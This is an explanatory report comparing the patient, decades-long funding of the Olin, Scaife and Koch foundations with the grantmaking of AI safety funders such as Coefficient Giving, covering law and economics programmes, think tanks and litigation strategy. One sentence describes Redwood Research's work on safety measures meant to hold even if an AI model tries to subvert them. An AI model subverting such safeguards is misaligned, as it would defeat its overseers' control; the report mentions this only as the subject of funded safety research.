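# The Olin, Scaife and Koch foundations' patient funding as a model for AI safety funders

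## The three foundations and the AI safety funders compared with them

From the 1970s onward, the John M. Olin Foundation, the foundations of Richard Mellon Scaife and those of the brothers Charles and David Koch paid for much of the intellectual work of the American political right. They gave money to professors, law schools, student groups, magazines and think tanks, in many cases for decades and without asking for a new law or a court victory in return. Patient funding is money committed for years without requiring near-term policy results. The payoff lag is the time between a grant and the change the donor hoped for.

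Some funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, have looked to these foundations for lessons. Patient funding may be too slow for them, depending on their AI timelines, which are their beliefs about how likely transformative AI is to arrive by each future year. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A donor who expects it within five years cannot wait twenty for a law school programme to produce judges, but one who thinks it may take thirty years perhaps can.

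### Olin, Scaife and Koch

John M. Olin (1892–1982) made his money by expanding his family's gunpowder mill into a large chemicals business. He created his foundation in 1953 and for years ran it conventionally, with annual grants to Cornell, his old university, and to other causes. Unrest on campuses during the Vietnam War, Cornell's included, changed his mind about what the money was for. By the account in Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*, he turned in the early 1970s to defending free enterprise and limited government, and wanted "to help preserve the system which made its accumulation possible in only two lifetimes". (The Roundtable is an association of donors, and Olin was one of its backers.)

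Olin chose William Simon, a former Treasury secretary, to succeed him as the foundation's president in 1977, and Simon held the post until his death in 2000. Two executive directors handled the daily work. Michael Joyce shaped the early years before leaving to run the Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee, which Philanthropy Roundtable describes as a force with many of the same goals. James Piereson, who had given up an academic career, ran the office for the next two decades and became the foundation's last president.

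Olin gave away about $370 million and closed in 2005, because its founder had told it to spend everything within a generation of his death, a plan known as a spend-down. The foundation was never large. Its assets never exceeded $118 million according to National Review (2005), or $150 million according to Philanthropy Roundtable, while the Ford Foundation had $11 billion in 2004. Olin could give away more than twice its peak assets because its investments returned 12 to 18 percent a year during the long rise in share prices after 1982. At its height it spent $20 million a year, about three times what a foundation of its size would spend if it meant to last forever.

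Law and economics, the study of legal rules with the tools of economics, received the largest share of that money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Reinventing Philanthropy on the Right* reports $40 million over fifteen years for programmes at Harvard, Stanford, Yale and other universities. Olin followed a beachhead strategy of starting small programmes at elite universities and expecting others to copy them. It also supported the 1982 conference of law students and professors that the Federalist Society grew out of. Among think tanks, it backed the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute, the Hoover Institution and the Manhattan Institute.

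The Olin Foundation funded people who disagreed with one another. Francis Fukuyama gave his "end of history" lecture at an Olin centre in Chicago and published it in a journal founded with Olin money, while his best-known critic, Samuel Huntington, headed an Olin institute at Harvard. This resembles what later writers call spread betting, which means funding many different people and strategies and judging them as a group, because nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed.

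"Scaife" refers to several institutions. Sarah Mellon Scaife, an heir to the Mellon banking and oil fortune, created the Sarah Scaife Foundation and gave mostly to education, medicine and museums in Pittsburgh. Her son Richard Mellon Scaife (1932–2014), a newspaper publisher, steered it toward public policy after her death. He also founded the smaller Carthage Foundation, which merged into the Sarah Scaife Foundation at the end of 2014. The Allegheny Foundation gives mainly to western Pennsylvania. Its larger recipients include a food bank, an art museum and a trolley museum, according to TribLIVE's *Scaife bestows 'game-changing' legacy of giving to region, nation*, an article in Scaife's former newspaper. The political history concerns the Sarah Scaife and Carthage foundations and some family trusts.

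There is no definitive total for the Scaife foundations' giving. In the magazine investigation *Citizen Scaife*, Rothmyer (1981) put it at about $100 million for conservative causes and found that the most sensitive gifts passed through a trust with no legal duty to publish its accounts. The Washington Post later counted $340 million between 1962 and 1998, a figure repeated by InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site. Militarist Monitor gives $635 million for 1985 to 2012, citing the website Conservative Transparency. The last two counts can't be added together because they overlap by fourteen years and the third appears to include gifts of every kind.

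Scaife cared about defence more than the other donors did. Military and intelligence institutes lead Rothmyer's list of recipients, with $5.3 million for the Center for Strategic and International Studies alone. Free-market economics came second, with about $3 million going to the Law and Economics Center, which ran courses for federal judges. Heritage depended on him early on, and in 1976 Scaife money made up 42 percent of its $1 million budget.

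Grantees seldom met Scaife and dealt instead with aides such as Richard Larry. Michael Gleba, who later ran the Sarah Scaife Foundation, recalled that Scaife had commissioned advice on how to give, and that his advisers favoured giving smaller amounts every year for a long time rather than making large, conspicuous one-time gifts. (A long-term grant may be restricted to one named project or left for the organisation to spend as it sees fit, which is called general operating support.) The foundation continued after Scaife died. He left it $369.4 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bequests Put Conservative Billionaire Richard Scaife Atop List* (2016), and its minimum annual giving roughly doubled, to nearly $38 million.

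The Koch money comes from Koch Industries, a privately held industrial conglomerate, and has gone through even more channels. The Center for Public Integrity examined tax filings for 2013 and found six private foundations linked to one or both brothers, plus the separate Charles Koch Institute. One of the six gave scholarships, and another gave small grants to musicians and artists. David Koch's own foundation was paying for a theatre renovation at Lincoln Center in New York. According to InfluenceWatch, his giving overall went largely to cancer research, hospitals and the performing arts.

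Of the three foundations, the Charles Koch Foundation matters most here. It pays for university programmes, most of them in free-market economics. According to its *2015 Annual Giving Report* (2017), it gave less than $200,000 in 1981 and more than $44 million in 2015.

Media Transparency's *Aggregated Grants from Koch Foundations* counts $131.9 million in grants from three Koch foundations between 1986 and 2006, with 1994 missing. George Mason University and its fundraising arm received about $25 million, the Cato Institute $13.2 million, and the foundation of the advocacy group Citizens for a Sound Economy $12.9 million. The total overstates the foundations' political giving, since a cancer charity and a ballet company are also among the largest recipients.

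Richard Fink, a long-time confidant of the Koch brothers, led one of the three Koch family foundations and presided over another Koch fund, according to SourceWatch's *Koch Family Foundations*. Charles Koch also founded or seeded the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center, the Institute for Humane Studies and the Institute for Justice, according to Cato's *Charles Koch*. His giving is still growing. *From Stand Together CEO Brian Hooks*, a 2023 memo to staff of the Koch philanthropic network, described a new grantmaker with $4.3 billion in assets.

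The three donors had somewhat different political aims. Libertarians want the state to do little in the economy, in private conduct and often in foreign policy. Conservatives of the period mostly shared the economics, but many also wanted a powerful military and a defence of traditional culture. Koch's policy money was largely libertarian. Scaife told the Washington Post that he supported "limited government, individual rights, and a strong defense". Olin funded free-market economics and also Allan Bloom, whose best-selling book attacked the state of American universities. But all three gave to Heritage and to the Federalist Society, which is one reason people often describe them as a single programme.

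### Why an AI funder studied them

In April 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a set of historical studies of how young fields grow. His subject was field-building, which means funding the people, centres, courses and meetings that a young area of research or advocacy needs. He said he chose cases mostly by how closely they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, when that field was very small, and by whether good histories of them existed.

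One of the cases was the conservative legal movement, the network of scholars, students, lawyers and donors that worked from the 1970s to move American law to the right. Muehlhauser follows Olin most closely among the movement's funders. He includes Scaife because its foundation received a 1980 memorandum by Michael Horowitz criticising the movement's early strategy. His account of the movement does not include the Koch foundations, so adding them extends the comparison beyond his text.

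Muehlhauser said he studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases quickly, and that he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the legal movement. For that case he relied on one book, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he thought might be the most impressive of the more than fifty histories he had read or skimmed. His chapter therefore adds little independent evidence about Olin, but it matters because it shows what a large AI safety funder took from the history, and when.

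His main conclusion was that most of the obvious ways to build a field (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres, student clubs) have been tried and often work. He also drew a warning from a related case, the rise of free-market economics after the Second World War. Free-market ideas happened to benefit large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to spread them, and he doubted that the same methods would work as well for ideas without such backers.

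The Open Society Foundations, a progressive funder, had taken an interest earlier and invited Piereson to a public conversation about what the left could learn from Olin's successes and failures.

### The AI safety funders

Olin was an industrialist who looked for scholars to defend a system he already believed in, whereas philanthropy on AI risk began with the thinkers. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how a few researchers, many of them from internet communities devoted to rationality and the far future, worked out the concern and lived on modest gifts from a small circle of donors. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good, became a major influence in the 2010s. Campos and Schiff call the result an elite-led project, more like the nuclear safety community than a mass movement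 such as environmentalism. It resembles the foundations at least in being led by an elite.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It took its present name in November 2025. Berger (2026) explains in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the change reflected a growing number of donors. Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025 across all its causes.

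Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The post gives two main reasons for the rapid increase: transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and many new donors may soon enter the field, which would need organisations able to use their money well. Muehlhauser still works there and now recommends grants himself.

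Those totals cover technical safety research, security and field-building. The announcement gives no matching figure for policy research, the work closest to what Olin and Scaife funded, and the other evidence is indirect. In July 2026 the organisation hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to oversee its American AI policy work (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). According to an advertisement for his new team, Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, applicants should expect to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes substantially more. If that holds for each new grantmaker, a team of several would allocate something like $100 million a year, but this is a guess from a job description.

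An independent tally by the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, puts Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 at about $400 million. That is some $50 million more than the organisation's own figure, but the tally uses different categories, so the gap does not measure policy spending.

The same digest estimates what the other main funders give to AI safety. Many of its numbers are best guesses, and it may count some money twice.

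| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Good Ventures |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises several large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in the AI company OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
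| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

On these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of the six funders' money falls from about 75% in 2025 to under 60% in 2026. It remains dominant, but an organisation it turns down has more alternative sources of funding than a year earlier.

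### One month and one lifetime

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building. In nominal dollars, that is 95 percent of the roughly $370 million that Olin gave in its whole existence.

Adjusting for inflation changes the comparison considerably. American consumer prices in 2026 are roughly three times those of 1985 and 1.7 times those of 2005. If Olin had spent all its money in 1985, the total would be worth about $1.1 billion today; if it had spent everything in 2005, its final year, the total would be worth about $630 million. A middle estimate assumes Olin spent it all in the early 1990s, when its spending peaked. Prices are now about 2.3 times what they were then, which puts Olin's lifetime giving at around $850 million. August's commitments are about two fifths of that, and the 2026 total would still exceed it if it passes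 $1 billion.

The AI safety funders are not short of money by Olin's standards, and advice that assumes they are is probably out of date. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. The comparison with Olin shows little more than that money is not scarce, because commitments may take years to pay out. A recent grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research covers two years, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. A single month's total can also be unusual. Coefficient Giving's total also omits policy research, while Olin's includes all its giving.

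Funding AI safety laboratories also costs much more than funding law professors did, because the laboratories need computing power and have to compete with AI companies for staff. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations put at least $4.45 million into law and economics, which Open Philanthropy converts to over $9 million in 2017 dollars. In roughly those years, Olin-funded programmes opened at eight universities.

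Olin also had about thirty years to watch students become professors and judges, and a larger budget does not speed up anyone's career. Coefficient Giving similarly says that its grantees need time to hire and plan, so it values a dollar that reaches them today more than one that arrives in two years.

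## Choosing which institutions to influence

A donor willing to wait decades for results still has to choose what to fund first: professors, policy analysts, litigators, campaigners or advertisements aimed at voters. Olin and Koch put much of their money into universities, and the reasoning for this dates back at least to a 1949 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek.

### Hayek's and Kristol's advice

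To explain socialism's influence, Hayek argued in *The Intellectuals and Socialism* that theorists constructed it and intellectuals adopted it, then persuaded workers, after long effort, to make it their programme. He said it had never started as a working-class movement. In Germany, he wrote, socialist ideals already governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals towards the end of the nineteenth century, many years before socialism shaped the country's politics.

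Hayek called these intellectuals, most of whom were not original thinkers, "secondhand dealers in ideas". His list includes journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, as well as doctors and scientists who talk about subjects outside their own. These people decide which experts the public hears about. They can't study most questions closely, so they judge a new idea by how well it fits their existing general beliefs. Hayek thought that once the more active of them accept a set of beliefs, its wider acceptance is "almost automatic and irresistible".

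If Hayek was right, persuading the experts is not enough. He believed that most economists had always opposed socialism, and that it spread anyway because the intermediaries who pass ideas to the public preferred the minority of economists who favoured it. Controlling an institution doesn't help much either. He argued that newspapers with capitalist owners and universities with conservative governing boards had moved opinion to the left because their staff followed their own convictions.

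Hayek also thought that free-market liberals were too practical. An economist who wants to influence officials has to propose things that could pass this year, and so gives up the long-range speculation that attracts young intellectuals. Hayek wanted a "liberal Utopia" to compete with the socialist one. He warned that a movement that tests its members for "soundness" will drive away the people it needs.

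The evidence in the essay is thin. Hayek describes a sequence of events in a handful of countries, and intellectual fashion could change before politics simply because both respond to the same wars and depressions. He says only that the delay is a matter of time and doesn't estimate its length. Open Philanthropy found that his strategy roughly fits the later revival of free-market economics, but that luck mattered a lot. The inflation and stagnation of the 1970s discredited the rival school just when an alternative was ready.

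Irving Kristol, a magazine editor and *Wall Street Journal* columnist, gave American donors similar advice, using an American example. Schambra (2006) recounts in *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?* that Kristol told them to stop paying for self-serving business publicity and to imitate the older progressive foundations. Carnegie, Rockefeller and Russell Sage, and later Ford, had paid for research universities such as Chicago, early think tanks such as Brookings, and bodies that coordinated research in economics and the social sciences. Schambra thinks those institutions dominated American policy for much of the twentieth century.

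Schambra, who worked in conservative philanthropy, doubts that the imitation explains the right's success. He argues that progressive policy was already in trouble by the late 1960s, before most of the conservative institutions existed. He credits the foundations with funding one thing that probably nobody else would have, scholarship on the political ideas of the American founders. This scholarship gave libertarians and religious conservatives a common language. Companies would have funded free-market economics anyway, and churches would have defended tradition. His argument suggests that donors should ask who else would fund the work, a test missing from Hayek's essay.

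Kristol had a low opinion of foundations that invent their own projects. In Philanthropy Roundtable's interview *There is no Third Sector*, he said they should be "parasitic on intellectual enterprise", meaning that they should find and support people already doing good work. He and William Simon, Olin's president, had set up a small grantmaker that gave the Federalist Society about $40,000 at the start. They tried the same thing in divinity schools and it failed completely, in Kristol's view because the faculties were so far to the left that there was no way in. Conservatives were a minority in law schools too, so being outnumbered does not by itself explain the failure.

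### Fink's three stages

In *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink, 2012; first version 1996), Richard Fink, the Koch brothers' adviser, proposed a scheme for choosing among the kinds of institution that ask a foundation for money. He took it from Hayek's economics rather than from Hayek's essay on intellectuals. Hayek had described how an economy produces more consumer goods by first investing in tools and materials. Robinson Crusoe, for example, catches fish by hand until he has saved enough food to spend a few days making a net.

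Fink applied this to ideas. Universities produce the raw material in the form of abstract concepts and theories, which a layperson often can't follow. Think tanks turn the theories into proposals for real problems. Activist groups then put the proposals into terms that citizens can understand and act on, and build coalitions to press for a change in the law.

Fink was frank about the weaknesses of each. Universities may show no tangible results for decades, and academics tend to write for one another. Think tanks produce more papers than anyone could read, and too often measure their success in inches of press coverage. Activists lose sight of the larger purpose and compromise too easily. Fink, who ran a foundation in a family network that funded every stage, concluded that donors need all three. That is plausible, but it doesn't much help a donor who can afford only one.

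Property law offers a real example of an idea passing through Fink's stages, though Fink did not trace one himself. In 1985 Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, published *Takings*, which argued that the Constitution limits the seizure of private property far more strictly than the courts had held. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that Charles Koch helped to start, put this kind of argument to practical use. It documented thousands of cases in which local governments had seized, or threatened to seize, homes and shops for private developers, and it sued on the owners' behalf. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against the homeowners in one of those suits, *Kelo v. City of New London*. The decision was so unpopular that, after campaigns in which the institute's own organisers took part, more than forty states passed laws restricting the practice, though some of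 the laws were weak.

That took twenty years and only loosely fits Fink's scheme. One organisation did the think tank's work and some of the activists' work. Epstein's book was only one influence on it. No donor had planned the final push, which came from public anger at a case the institute had lost.

Charles Koch favoured funding scholars well before Fink published. *Donor Intent of the Koch network* (2018), by the hostile campaign group UnKoch My Campus, reproduces a 1974 speech in which he told businessmen that political action was less cost-effective than education, and that backing talented free-market scholars was better than mass advertising. In 1978 he wrote that a shortage of talent had been the biggest problem in fifteen years of giving, and that projects had succeeded or failed depending on whether good people were available to work on them.

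Fink's comparison with manufacturing leaves out the students whom universities train. In 2014 Kevin Gentry, an official of the Charles Koch Foundation, told a meeting of donors that students from the university programmes went on to staff think tanks and the state chapters of activist groups. He wanted money from these donors, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was even roughly right, universities supplied those organisations with employees as well as theories, and a donor could value a professor for the students alone.

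### Why elite law schools came first

Olin concentrated on universities more than Fink's scheme would require. James Piereson, its executive director, says in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Planting Seeds of Liberty* that about $200 million of the roughly $350 million it had spent over two decades went to academic programmes. He says the staff rarely thought about making their views dominant on campus and wanted only "beachheads" from which other voices could challenge the prevailing ones.

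The beachhead strategy depends on academic hierarchy. The most prestigious universities produce the ideas that shape whole disciplines and train young professors who then teach elsewhere. A programme at Harvard or Yale can therefore spread to universities the donor never funded. Law schools also appealed to Olin's staff and trustees, who thought they had unusual influence over government. John Olin already knew Henry Manne, one of the pioneers of law and economics, and had become interested in the subject through him.

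Piereson prefers large institutions because a programme can survive in some part of a big university even if most of the faculty dislike it, whereas the professors at a small college can easily unite to kill it. Olin also looked for a tenured professor at the university who wanted to run the programme. Piereson quotes a friend at another foundation, who told him "We fund the chefs, not the restaurants," and he advises a donor who can't find such a professor to go to another university.

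Even a good insider could fail at the wrong institution. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, describes two of Manne's failures in a review of conservative giving to universities. At the University of Rochester in the late 1960s, he had a willing administration and a fairly sympathetic faculty but could not raise the money. At Emory University in the early 1980s, he had Olin's money, but the administration did not support him.

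The Koch foundations spread their university money much more widely than Olin, which was counting on other institutions to imitate the ones it funded. By 2015 the Koch foundations had spent nearly $150 million at 307 institutions, according to the Urban Institute. A third of it went to George Mason University, a public university in Virginia that was far from the top of the academic hierarchy. The remaining $100 million averaged about $330,000 for each of the others. Funding one large base and a small presence at about 300 other institutions makes more sense for a donor who wants to recruit students than for one who wants to change what a discipline considers respectable.

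### A wrong choice and its correction

In litigation, the foundations first backed the wrong kind of institution. Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer, was a prominent advocate of fighting in court. In a 1971 memorandum for the US Chamber of Commerce, written shortly before he joined the Supreme Court, he told business that liberal groups were exploiting the courts and that it should do the same. Those groups included public-interest law firms, which are nonprofits that bring cases to change policy.

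Southworth (2005), in *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"*, describes what happened next, drawing partly on interviews with 72 lawyers for conservative and libertarian groups. The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in California in 1973. By 1978 an umbrella organisation had created six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington. Olin, the Sarah Scaife Foundation and businesses helped pay for the early firms. Rothmyer counted a dozen conservative legal groups in 1981 and found that Scaife funded all of them.

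Regional firms suited people who believed Washington had too much power, but officials in Washington made the rules these people wanted to change. One lawyer told Southworth that liberal groups got results through lunches with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and calls from reporters who knew them, and that a firm in Sacramento could have neither. The early conservative firms mostly filed amicus briefs, which are arguments an outsider submits in someone else's case. They rarely chose the case or the client, so they could slow their opponents down but had little chance to set the agenda.

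Local business money made this worse. Open Philanthropy, drawing on Steven Teles's history of the movement, reports that businessmen who supported free markets in principle tended to stop when a regulation protected their own company. A law firm that depended on their money could not easily bring the most important cases.

Michael Horowitz, a lawyer who later became general counsel of the budget office under President Reagan, set this out for the donors. He persuaded the Scaife Foundation to pay for a study of the conservative firms. His scathing 1980 report, in effect an attack on Scaife's own grants, circulated widely among donors and activists.

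Horowitz wanted firms that specialised in issues, not regions, and he wanted most of them near Washington. He wrote that they had to become independent of business, because a movement that worked for clients who could afford their own lawyers would have no effect on American life. He called most of their staff "appallingly mediocre" and complained that they had no ties to scholars or leading law schools. Donors could easily measure activity by counting amicus briefs, but they learned little about influence that way.

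Horowitz's deeper complaint was that conservative firms had done nothing to change how young lawyers saw their choices. Students believed they could either serve the public, which meant working for liberal causes, or sell out to a private firm. He thought conservative firms would compete only when they could recruit law review editors and former judges' clerks, who had the most choice about where to work. He told foundations to stop supporting most of the existing groups. He exempted the Pacific and Mountain States foundations from many of his criticisms, but not from the one about location.

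Many donors withdrew during the 1980s. A lawyer told Southworth that they "thought they hadn't gotten their money's worth". The donors moved money into long intellectual projects, research for planned series of lawsuits, and new groups, including the Federalist Society. The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* credits the Horowitz report more than Powell's memorandum with starting the movement's success. That may overstate one document's influence, since Open Philanthropy mentions lesser-known reports that reached similar conclusions.

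The best-known firms of the second generation are the Center for Individual Rights, founded in 1989, and the Institute for Justice, founded in 1991. Both relied mainly on foundations and individual donors who had no stake in the cases. The Institute for Justice copied the civil rights lawyers of the NAACP, looking for sympathetic clients and arguing to the public as well as to judges. The Center for Individual Rights looked for the strongest legal argument and worried less about how the client would look in the newspapers.

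The Center for Individual Rights and the Institute for Justice repeatedly reached the Supreme Court. In 1995 the Center won a ruling that a public university could not refuse to fund a student magazine because it was religious, and in 2000 it persuaded the Court to strike down part of a federal law on violence against women. The Institute won a 2005 case that opened interstate wine sales. Teles, whom Open Philanthropy quotes, wrote that no first-generation firm came close to this record despite the millions donors had spent.

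The contrast is probably less sharp than that. The Pacific Legal Foundation, still based in Sacramento, won an important property case in the Supreme Court in 1987 and has won many more since, so a firm could succeed far from Washington. The newer firms also argued before more conservative judges. Southworth (2025) notes that scholars usually attribute the recent transformation of constitutional law to the appointment of judges, and this surely explains some of the newer firms' success too. Horowitz was right about many things, but we can't tell from the newer firms' win record how much each of his recommendations contributed.

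Teles also concluded that change came from new organisations, while the old ones adapted late or not at all. In funding the new ones, the foundations were still being parasitic in Kristol's sense, despite his advice to back existing groups, because the founders already had their own plans when they went looking for donors. These founders were lawyers who, as Southworth found, had typically worked at the older organisations.

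The correction was slow. Horowitz's report came seven years after the Pacific Legal Foundation opened, and the Institute for Justice opened eleven years after that. A funder who expects transformative AI within five years would not have time to recover from the same mistake.

### What Coefficient Giving chose

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the funder's AI grants by three aims rather than by type of institution. Visibility means helping society see what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Safeguards are technical and policy measures against those risks. Capacity means the supply of people and institutions able to work on them.

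For visibility, Coefficient Giving has funded Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking ability from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, and Epoch AI, whose figures newspapers and the British government cite. These grants would have made sense to Hayek, since they provide information to the people who inform everybody else. Under safeguards, it lists Redwood Research, which designs safety measures meant to hold even if an AI model tries to subvert them, and work on hardware and model security at two think tanks, RAND and the Center for New American Security. The capacity grants pay for scholarships and training. One recipient, MATS, pairs new researchers with mentors and reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

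The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the closest thing in AI safety to an Olin beachhead. Open Philanthropy launched it at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million over five years. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET's staff compile data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance for officials, researchers and journalists, and Coefficient Giving lists the center under "visibility".

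In Fink's scheme CSET spans two stages, because it does a think tank's work with the standing of a university. It also meets most of Horowitz's demands, since it is in Washington, specialises in a subject, and got its founding money from a foundation rather than from companies with business before the government, although the fortune behind that foundation came from Facebook.

The differences from Olin are just as large. Olin wanted a tenured professor already in place and usually committed money for three years at a time. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET, a new centre under a director from government. Piereson expected Olin to spend around $60 million on law and economics across all its universities before the foundation closed. CSET's founding grant, for a single centre, was nearly as large in nominal dollars and perhaps half as large after inflation. That money buys a shorter wait for results,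 because many of CSET's readers already hold office, whereas Olin's students needed decades to become judges.

The table uses Fink's stages to compare Koch recipients with the AI safety examples that Coefficient Giving names. Training has its own row because it supplies people to every stage.

| Stage | Koch example | AI safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and basic research | George Mason University | Cybench, LAB-Bench (a biology test), Redwood Research, Epoch AI, Theorem (software verification) |
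| Think tanks | Cato Institute | CSET, RAND, Center for New American Security |
| Activist groups | Citizens for a Sound Economy | None |
| Training | Institute for Humane Studies | MATS, BlueDot Impact, scholarships |

Some of the placements are debatable, and Epoch AI could go in either of the top two rows. Coefficient Giving also picked these examples to attract donors, so it may have left out grants that some of them would dislike. However, the amounts suggest the same pattern. None of the August 2026 commitments went to advocacy, and the recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI are each larger than CSET's founding grant. AI safety funders have favoured research and training, invested less but still seriously in think tanks, and apparently neglected activist groups. Without a figure for policy grants, a percentage for each stage would be a guess.

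Part of the reason is who the donor is. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient Giving also says that right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and European groups from having European ones. Olin, Scaife and Koch rarely had this problem, because they were funding their own side. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. That estimate comes from a fundraising appeal and covers more than advocacy, but it suggests that good opportunities are going unfunded.

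The gap matters less for some purposes than Fink's scheme implies. Testers already use Cybench and LAB-Bench on new models before release, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has taken up the kind of research that Redwood pioneered. Neither required anyone to organise voters. A law that binds unwilling companies, however, needs votes in a legislature, and Fink believed that think tanks are good at designing policy but much less able to get it enacted.

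## Building a field of scholarship: the law and economics programmes

Courts can change what a law means without a legislative vote, and the conservative foundations spent heavily on changing how law professors and judges think. Their most thorough attempt was in law and economics, a subject that a handful of scholars in Chicago started in the 1940s and that was a normal part of American legal education by the late 1980s. This part of the foundations' work also has the best statistical evidence, but that evidence concerns a two-week course for judges, and most of Olin's money went to law schools.

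### An idea from Chicago

According to Open Philanthropy, Friedrich Hayek arranged for the Volker Fund, an older free-market foundation, to pay to bring the economist Aaron Director to the University of Chicago, where Director became one of the founders of law and economics. It remained a niche topic at Chicago and Yale through the 1960s.

Lawyers usually ask who was in the right in a dispute, while economists ask how the ruling will change what people do later, and the difference can decide a case. Suppose a manufacturer has promised a machine to one customer, and a second customer then offers $50,000 more for it. The first customer could buy a similar machine elsewhere for $20,000 more. If a court makes the manufacturer pay only that $20,000, the manufacturer will break the contract and still come out $30,000 ahead, while the first customer is no worse off.

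But if the contract requires whoever breaks it to pay $60,000, the manufacturer will deliver as promised, and the machine will go to the customer who values it less, unless the parties can agree on a new deal. A judge who sees a contract mainly as a promise would enforce the clause because both sides signed it, while one who accepts the economic argument would strike it out and award $20,000.

Economists call this efficient breach. The working paper *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) credits Richard Posner, a leading scholar of the field who became a federal appeals judge, with turning the theory into law in a 1985 case, Lake River v. Carborundum. Posner used the argument there and refused to enforce a penalty clause. But Illinois law already banned such clauses, and he doubted that the ban made sense between two experienced companies. Economic reasoning can more easily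 change a result where statutes and precedents leave the judge a choice.

### Manne's courses for professors

Henry Manne, who had degrees in both subjects, took law and economics beyond Chicago and Yale. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and of economists to form a joint committee and recruited some of the most eminent people in both fields, but this first attempt failed. One of the recruits, the economist George Stigler, wondered why lawyers and economists should suddenly give up their long indifference to each other.

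Gindis and Medema (2025), who have studied the records, report that the committee completed one project in ten years, a study of liability for defective products that scholars debated for a day at Stanford in 1969. Nobody had money for a second project. Manne turned to other plans, new leaders brought in less zealous members with a wider range of views, and the two associations let the committee lapse in 1975.

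Gindis and Medema think the failure taught Manne that he would have to teach professors economics, because some at Stanford had seen little use in it, and that he needed an organisation he controlled, with a regular income. In 1971 he opened a summer school in economics for law professors at the University of Rochester, nicknamed "Pareto in the Pines" after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Spotlight* (1976), names free-market economists such as Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz among the teachers, and ties this kind of teaching to progress towards a free economy.

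In 1974 Manne moved the school to the University of Miami and founded the Law and Economics Center, the first academic research centre for the subject. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) reports that more than a thousand professors eventually took the two-week course. Henry Butler is a valuable source but not an impartial one. He was Manne's friend and ran the centre for a time before resigning in anger, and he later held a chair named after Charles and David Koch's parents.

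Olin's first grant for law and economics, $100,000, went to the Miami centre in the year it opened, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The centre also ran Olin fellowships, which put people with graduate training in economics through law school. Of the 33 fellows, who included Butler, 16 went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is a high proportion, but there is no comparison group, and people with graduate training in economics were probably more likely than most law students to want an academic career.

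The centre moved with Manne to Emory University in 1980 and to George Mason University in 1986, when he became dean of its law school. He built the school's whole curriculum around economics, which no American law school had done before.

### Olin's programmes at elite law schools

Inspired by Manne's Miami centre, Olin began funding programmes at the most prestigious law schools in the early 1980s, in line with its beachhead strategy. Chicago, Yale and Harvard were among the first. Other schools then felt pressure to keep up, and between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes started at Pennsylvania, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto.

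The programmes were cheap to fund. Olin and other conservative foundations are recorded as spending at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, or about $900,000 a year. Olin alone had spent more than $68 million by the time it closed in 2005, which Philanthropy Roundtable divides into about $50 million for law schools and $20 million for individual research and special programmes. Unless the figure for the late 1980s misses a great deal, Olin spent more than nine tenths of its money outside those years, when the programmes spread fastest.

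Some of the later money went to long-term support. Twenty years after the Olin foundation closed, its gifts still help to fund student fellowships of up to $8,000 at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *2025-26 Research Grants and Fellowship Support*.

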